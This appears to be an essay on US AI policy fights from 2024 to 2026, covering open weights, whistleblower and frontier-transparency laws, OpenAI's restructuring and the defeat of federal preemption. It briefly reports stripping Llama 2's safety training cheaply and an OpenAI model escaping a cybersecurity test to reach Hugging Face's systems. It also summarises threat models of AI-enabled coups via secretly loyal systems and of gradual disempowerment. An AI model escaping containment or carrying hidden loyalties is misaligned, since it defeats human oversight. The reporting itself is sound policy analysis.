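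The case for restricting the release of model weights is that release can't be undone and that users can remove the safeguards afterward. Meta had invested in safety testing for its Llama 2 Chat model before publishing the weights. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the model's safety training with one graphics processor and $200, after which it answered the great majority of harmful requests. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or cut off a customer, but it can't do either for a model whose weights thousands of people already have.

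NTIA largely sided with the advocates of openness. In July 2024 it advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. A Biden rule in January 2025 imposed the government's only export control on model weights, which covered closed models and exempted published ones. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control, leaving no export classification for model weights.

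The leading open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months, which strengthens part of each argument and weakens another part. Openness has become a more credible check on the large American laboratories, because customers and researchers who distrust them have a good alternative. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and running a very large model still takes expensive hardware, so this check depends on other powerful companies.

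For catastrophic-risk researchers, the short gap means that a dangerous ability found in a closed model may soon be available without safeguards, leaving governments and companies little time to prepare. It also makes a US-only ban on releasing weights much less useful, since Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs. Export controls on chips may slow those developers, which gives catastrophic-risk groups another reason to support the chip bills.

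The strongest remaining case for restriction applies to the first open release at each new level of ability, because a second model of similar strength adds little danger once the first is public. A short delay before that first release, long enough to test the model and fix the systems it could attack, would therefore make more sense than a permanent ban. But some authority would still have to decide when a researcher may publish, a power that digital-rights groups organised against in 2024.

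## 2024 to 2026: whistleblowers, transparency laws and the OpenAI restructuring

Controls on chips, cloud customers or model weights require new government powers over people who use or publish AI. Civil-liberties advocates find lab oversight easier to accept because its duties fall on a few large developers. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan, or barring it from punishing employees who criticise it, does not give officials access to customers' files. Catastrophic-risk researchers want the same rules because most of the evidence about dangerous models is inside the companies that make them.

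### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled Right to Warn. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI and human extinction, so both civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers could find their own concerns in the letter. They wrote that companies knew a great deal about these risks but had only weak obligations to inform governments and none to inform the public. Employees could share this information themselves, they argued, if confidentiality agreements did not stop them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks did not involve breaking the law.

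The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to tolerate open debate, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information after other routes had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the company backed down after press coverage.

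The letter made an exception for trade secrets but did not mention users. An employee who wants to prove that a chatbot is dangerous may need to show real conversations, some of them very private. A privacy lawyer would probably want a whistleblower law to specify who may see those conversations.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill would cover employees and independent contractors, who would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. If their employer retaliated, they could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using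 arbitration clauses to keep such disputes out of court.

Federal law already uses the "substantial and specific" standard, but only for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The bill also covers reports of lawbreaking, so it would probably protect an engineer who reported that a hiring tool violated anti-discrimination law.

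The bill's cosponsors include the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), the first endorsements came from whistleblower organisations and groups concerned with advanced AI, including the Center for AI Policy and Encode. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in June 2025 to support the bill. CDT, Demand Progress and the digital-rights group Public Knowledge signed alongside Encode and the Secure AI Project, which works on laws for frontier developers. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC did not sign, and neither did the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

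The bill had broad support but did not get a vote. A year later it was still in the committee that first received it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August the amendment was still a proposal.

### California's SB 53

California moved faster. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend an alternative. They reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, put much of their advice into law. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

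SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The state sets no standard for what the framework must achieve. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger and within 15 days otherwise, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

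Besides CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, SB 53 kept the old threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the records on cloud customers.

Wiener weakened the bill again in September 2025 to meet industry objections. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The full duties now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which was a serious loss because companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for flaws. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. They are protected if they report a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk, but not if they report only that a model is biased. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or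 seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Two other provisions ought to trouble civil-liberties advocates. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not plan for what a federal agency might lawfully do with its model. The public also cannot use California's open-records law to obtain incident reports or whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general, and gets anonymised yearly summaries instead. Some secrecy is necessary to protect whistleblowers and keep security flaws from attackers, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the state acts on these reports.

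Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Supporters included the state's main union federation, the Future of Life Institute, SEIU California and the children's media group Common Sense Media. Anthropic also supported the bill, arguing that it would "formalize practices" that it and other frontier companies already followed. This indicates that SB 53 required little new of those companies, though a legal duty makes it harder for them to abandon such practices under competitive pressure.

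Chamber of Progress and four other business groups opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They objected to a special whistleblower law for one industry and argued that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, a point Newsom had made about SB 1047.

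The committee's list of supporters includes the privacy groups Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The ACLU, EFF, EPIC and CDT are not listed as supporters or opponents, although the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

Oakland Privacy's support is the best evidence that the changes mattered, because in 2024 it, like EFF, had offered only conditional support. EFF took no listed position this time, even though its main privacy objection and several others no longer applied. The sponsors of SB 1047 might therefore have failed to win EFF over in 2024 even if they had dropped the customer-records provision.

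The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 and approved the final version by 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. Legislators resisted, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that they amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and won a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to enforce the law.

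Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each large developer every year, a requirement that California had given up. The rest of the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

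| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework. A company with a poor framework could pass and still release something dangerous. TechNet worried instead that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards exist.

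Illinois also reserved the regulation of AI to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 bars local governments from regulating frontier models, which they were unlikely to do anyway. A broader ban could hurt civil-liberties advocates more, because they won some of the first American limits on police facial recognition from city councils. How far the Illinois provision reaches will depend largely on how courts interpret it.

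Disclosure laws also raise a free-speech problem because they force companies to speak. Lawyers have suggested this as a ground for challenging the New York law. It may be one reason some free-speech groups are cautious about such laws, though none of the large ones has cited it as a reason for staying out of the California campaign.

### Who should control OpenAI?

While legislators were writing these laws, several groups tried to hold OpenAI to an earlier promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. In late 2024 it announced a plan to end that control in order to raise money on ordinary commercial terms. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object to the plan because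 both supervise charities.

On 29 January 2025, the leaders of 27 California foundations and nonprofits made the first large joint appeal, in a letter to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They argued that under charitable trust law, a nonprofit's assets belong to its public purpose, so investors cannot take them without paying full value. They had a good precedent in Blue Cross of California. When it moved most of its business into a for-profit company in the 1990s, regulators pressed it to fund two independent foundations with over $3 billion in cash and stock (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, 2025).

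In April more than 50 organisations, including unions and the racial-justice group Color of Change, formally petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the market value of the nonprofit's assets and ordered OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). They put the value at up to $300 billion. The coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI, included Economic Security Project and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil-rights legal group. Neither the ACLU nor EFF had signed the January letter.

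Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. In the same month, nine former employees joined legal scholars, AI researchers and nonprofit leaders in an open letter to both attorneys general. Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefited everyone, not to build it, and that the nonprofit's control over the company was the means of fulfilling that purpose. Goldman (2025) reported the signatories' warning that the restructuring would remove key safeguards.

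The two arguments lead to different remedies. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the charities were "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit", provided that someone accounted for the assets and an independent body received them. No price would have satisfied the former employees, because even a rich foundation could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model if it had no say over the company.

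Watchdogs were a third group. Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate power, had petitioned for action in September 2024. The Midas Project monitored whether AI companies kept their promises. Encode filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. This met the former employees' main demand, at least formally. The charities were not satisfied. In a statement collected in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell called for an independent public trust with no ties to for-profit interests.

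### The subpoenas

OpenAI meanwhile used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, which they described as overly broad and intimidating, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, by then a lawyer at Encode, as he sat down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI sought documents about Musk's part in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. He told the full story only after SB 53 had passed, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

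OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know whether competitors stood behind its critics. He also said that delivery by a sheriff is normal, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. He had a point about Encode, since a group that files a brief in a case can expect questions about who paid for it. That doesn't explain why OpenAI asked the Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers, which The Decoder also reported. Those conversations could reveal much about the group's campaign even if Musk had never funded it.

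Civil-liberties advocates have long dealt with demands like this. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil-rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because disclosure would deter people from joining. The subpoenaed groups could have made a similar argument, and free-speech lawyers would have been natural allies. But the protests that attracted attention came from the nonprofits themselves and from writers on AI safety. No major free-speech organisation is known to have filed a brief on the nonprofits' behalf. Civil-liberties advocates missed an easy opportunity to help catastrophic-risk researchers.

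### The October 2025 agreements

Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to the restructuring. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI accepted several conditions, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes:

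- The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors.
- The nonprofit's safety committee oversees the development of the technology and can stop a release.
- Within a year, at least two members of the nonprofit's board must not also sit on the company's board.

Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions to prioritise safety and keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, and that he would not oppose the plan in court.

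It is uncertain how much of this the campaigners achieved. EyesOnOpenAI calls itself one of the driving forces behind the California investigation. But both attorneys general, by their own accounts, had begun their reviews before the charities' first letter. Jennings started more than a year before the agreement, and Bonta a year and a half before it. The public pressure seems more likely to have strengthened their negotiating position on the terms than to have prompted the reviews.

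The safety committee's veto is stronger than anything in SB 53, but it depends on directors willing to use it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two boards largely overlap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That stake gives the foundation a financial reason to let a profitable product go ahead. One critic of OpenAI's safety record told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence.

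The charities got less than the former employees. No independent trust received the assets, and Fortune (2026) reported that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the foundation got fair value for what it gave up. The financial terms did receive some scrutiny, however. *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, published by WGMD, reports that Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

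The coalition tried again in May 2026, when a trial in Musk's lawsuit was producing new documents about OpenAI's leaders. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation before the company sold shares to the public, and for a review of the foundation's independence. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a coalition member, also accused OpenAI of making deals with the Trump administration for "mass surveillance systems" and autonomous weapons. Her accusation brought a civil-liberties complaint into a campaign about charitable money, though charity law offers only an indirect way to pursue it. By July Bonta's office had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI.

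### The ballot measure

OpenAI's opponents agreed more easily about a law the company helped write. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, a California ballot measure that would set rules for children's use of chatbots. The two had previously backed rival measures.

Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy soon circulated a letter to legislators. The signatories warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law (Common Cause, 2026). OpenAI put the measure on hold in February. In a joint statement, Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed the decision but promised to fight any bill that copied the measure (Fairplay, 2026).

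In March EPIC joined child-safety and technology groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They objected that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the groups wrote in a letter that EPIC (2026) quotes. Encode and Fairplay had made almost the same objection a month earlier. A civil-liberties group and a bridging organisation were defending the same principle, that a powerful company should not draft its own regulation, and neither had to compromise to do so.

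OpenAI turned to the legislature instead. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August 2026 in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. The critics had addressed their February letter to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's authors.

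## 2025: stopping a federal ban on state AI laws

While legislators in California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing such laws. On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill. The text, quoted in Hung (2026), barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems "or automated decision systems". The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

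Supporters of the moratorium wanted one set of rules, but it contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

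### What each community could lose

The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process, including ordinary data analytics, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. This definition covers a lot of software that predates ChatGPT. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), estimated which existing laws the moratorium would void.

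| State law | What it does | Haykel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2024 | Bars employers from using AI that discriminates | Likely void |
| Utah, 2024 | Requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI | Likely void |
| Maine, 2021 | Restricts facial surveillance by public officials | Possibly void |
| Texas, 2023 | Lets people opt out of automated profiling | Possibly void |
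| New Hampshire, 2024 | Bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public | Probably safe |

The uncertain cases depended on an exception for "generally applicable" laws, which cover AI only along with other technologies. A court might decide that Maine's law covered facial recognition in general and let it stand, or that facial recognition is now a form of AI and the ban blocked the law.

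Civil-liberties advocates therefore stood to lose laws already in force, while catastrophic-risk groups would mostly lose future ones, since SB 1047 had been vetoed and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had passed. The ban would still have hurt these groups badly, because state action in 2035 would come too late for people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years. Congress had passed neither a law on frontier models nor a comprehensive privacy law, so both communities had a better chance of making progress in state legislatures.

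### Two months of letters

On 19 May, 141 organisations sent Congress the letter published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Most of it concerned discrimination, chatbots that harm children, and biased decisions in health care, but one sentence mentioned "large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. CDT, EPIC and Access Now signed, as did Encode and ARI. So did DAIR, whose founder had attacked the call for a pause two years earlier. The ACLU, EFF, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were not among the signatories.

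Some groups campaigned as well as signing. Encode joined Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project in a campaign to track senators' votes and mobilise constituents, and Demand Progress counted more than 100,000 people who contacted Congress through its own campaigns. This took staff time, but it was a smaller commitment than working on an ally's priority, because all three groups already had this goal.

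Encode also worked with people who had little interest in surveillance or extinction. With Common Sense Media (2025) and two other youth groups, it led a child-safety letter from 77 organisations. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode and ARI helped to organise a letter from 260 Republican and Democratic state legislators from all 50 states.

Other groups campaigned separately. More than 50 civil-rights organisations, including the NAACP, wrote to senators in June, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The Future of Life Institute released a video advertisement and gave a series of interviews, which it lists in *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025). Anthropic also lobbied against the ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in *The New York Times*, according to Transformer's *The moratorium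 fight continues*.

State officials probably had more influence on Republican senators. On 16 May, forty attorneys general from both parties had objected to the moratorium. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors praised the rest of the budget bill but asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. They wanted to protect laws against sexually explicit AI images and the unauthorised use of people's likenesses. One of the governors was Bill Lee of Tennessee, and a senator from his state would soon decide the matter.

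### The failed compromise

Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions are about money. To satisfy that rule, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants, so that states wanting a share of a new $500 million fund would have to pause their AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording also endangered the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband, which gave rural states a new reason to worry. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says the tactic "backfired".

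Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. She wanted to protect laws on children's safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which prohibits using AI to copy musicians' voices. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and listed such laws as exempt.

That evening the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text by Arnold and Bullock (2025). They pointed out that the text protected the listed laws only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a company could sue and quite possibly win. They added that the same test might remove protection from facial recognition and data protection laws, which mattered more to civil-liberties advocates than to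 Blackburn.

EPIC (2025) made the same objection the next day. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it only named more kinds of law that would be exempt. The critics had the better reading, because the text added a test that the earlier version lacked.

On Monday more than 130 organisations repeated the warning in a letter led by Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance. The Future of Life Institute signed this one, as did Access Now, Oakland Privacy and several religious conservative groups. The podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis urged their audience to call senators, and reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that night she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted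 the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 on the morning of 1 July.

### What caused the result

The vote makes the opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for the amendment to remove the ban once he saw that he had lost. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it, and according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was opposing all amendments on principle. The same post quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents of the ban on Monday night. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united, so a fourth defector would have been enough to remove it. The outcome depended on very few people, above all Blackburn.

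The timing helps to narrow down what changed her mind. The attorneys general, the 141 organisations and the governors had all written before she made the deal. Their letters may have weakened support among other Republicans, but they can't by themselves explain why she reversed her position a day later. LawAI's analysis, the Monday letter and the conservative phone campaign all came between the deal and her reversal.

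Accounts differ on which of these mattered. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) stresses a "relentless campaign" by conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. Davis told AP that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* attributes Blackburn's reversal to the Monday letter and reports that she walked away when Cruz refused to remove the "burden" language. If that is right, the legal objection mattered a good deal, since general hostility to the industry would not have made her focus on one phrase, though the calls may have made her more willing to listen.

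The Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat in MIT Technology Review* summarises a more mundane explanation from the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The administration wanted the budget bill finished by 4 July and may have been willing to drop the ban to meet that deadline. This could explain why the White House didn't fight harder at the end, but not why Blackburn switched.

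Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups, including Encode, ARI and LawAI, a lot of credit, but calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Its author bets that a ban limited to rules like SB 1047 would have passed. This is speculation, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. On Sunday she accepted a deal that would have left both the Illinois hiring law and any future frontier law exposed, then dropped it because it failed to protect children and musicians. The two communities supplied organisers, lawyers and some of the arguments, but people with other concerns cast the decisive votes.

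Private records may hold better evidence. Call logs and emails from Blackburn's office for those two days would show who reached her staff and when. Republican vote counts from before and after the governors' letter would show whether it changed anyone's position. A measure that preempted only state rules on frontier AI and left child-safety laws alone would be a cleaner test, and some of the 2026 drafts in Congress came close to that.

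### Why the opponents stayed together

The 141 organisations acknowledged in their letter that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. They didn't have to settle those disagreements because they only needed to block the ban. EPIC could worry about hiring software and Encode about bioweapons without agreeing on which danger was greater. Defeating the ban would leave existing state laws in place without further action by the coalition.

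In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, Amba Kak said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." She thought it was harder to say what they did want.

There were already signs of disagreement on that. Haykel's paper for ARI opposed this moratorium but said that preemption was "not necessarily harmful", because uniform rules could spare small companies the cost of complying with many different ones. In the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" a "political nonstarter". This implies that a serious replacement might be acceptable. Three weeks later, Demand Progress published a letter to Trump declaring that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". The difference had no practical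 effect as long as nobody in Congress was offering a replacement.

### The defence bill

The second attempt came in November, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea. On 19 November, more than 250 organisations opposed it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which reused much of the May letter, including the sentence on bioweapons. Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed with CDT, EPIC and the AI Now Institute. ARI did not sign, but it publicised a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). A week later, 36 attorneys general also objected (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025).

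By then catastrophic-risk groups had their own law to defend, SB 53. Preemption threatened it as well as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in housing, employment and education.

Whistleblower groups showed how these interests could be linked in a letter of 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories, who included Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, strongly supported the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act but opposed any deal that traded it for preemption. They argued that a law protecting people who report violations is worth much less if there are no AI laws to violate. This comes close to the hardest kind of cooperation, which is refusing a benefit that would harm one's allies. But nobody had publicly offered the trade, and the signatories gave a self-interested reason for refusing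 it.

In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Opponents had an easier task than in the summer, because a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans could not pass it alone. Senator Markey's office (2025) was urging Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it contained preemption. The letters gave public support to that threat, but Democrats could carry it out only because of the 60-vote threshold.

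### The SANDBOX Act and the executive order

Cruz had meanwhile proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let the White House science office exempt AI companies from federal regulations for two years at a time, up to a total of ten. Companies would assess the risks themselves, and the office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. The office would also recommend regulations for Congress to repeal through a fast-track vote. Cruz argued that the act would give developers room to experiment while limiting risks to consumers.

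On 9 December the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) and more than 80 allied organisations called the bill "a moratorium by another name". CDT and EPIC signed, but no catastrophic-risk group did, and neither did Encode, Demand Progress or Economic Security Project Action. The Alliance for Secure AI criticised the bill separately. The most likely reason for these absences is that the bill would waive existing federal rules on matters such as labour, consumer protection and civil rights, and few of those rules covered catastrophic risk.

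Two days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list objectionable ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That promise addressed the concern that had lost Cruz the vote in July.

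EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that an executive order can't do what Congress had twice declined to do, but the federal government can still sue. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

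The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since the technology industry had long opposed the Colorado law. Still, civil-liberties advocates suffered a setback in the state with the best-known law on AI discrimination, while frontier laws spread to New York and Illinois. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override measures like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC told the commission it had no authority to preempt state law.

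## 2025 and 2026: concentrated power as a shared argument

Opponents of the 2025 preemption bills agreed on little beyond what to block. Meanwhile, writers in both communities warned in similar words that AI could give a few people power that nobody else can check. If they meant the same thing, the two communities might have a shared goal to campaign for as well as bills to defeat.

### Rule without soldiers or officials

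In August 1991 Soviet officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. People who seize power illegally have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
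- Someone inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few executives or officials could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

No government can yet run an army without soldiers, so the first route is some way off. The third needs less automation and could open up quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Rival governments, firms and institutions can restrain one another only if none can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and one developer might gain that large an advantage. The paper adds that these checks could be easier to preserve if the technology spreads to others.

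*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. Voting, strikes and boycotts help keep them that way, but the paper argues that the main reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. Pay for labour is about 60 percent of American output and consumer spending is about 70 percent, so businesses need people as both workers and customers.

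AI could end that dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper, faster AI will outcompete one that doesn't, and governments will feel similar pressure. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and strikes become less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens. Voters could in principle stop this, but companies would use their new wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them richer. People might live comfortably but decide very little or, in the worse outcome, lose the competition with AI systems for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

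Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do no paid work, yet governments look after them, largely because they vote. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's labour. Oil states come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, though Norway is both rich in oil and democratic. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in all the gradual scenarios.

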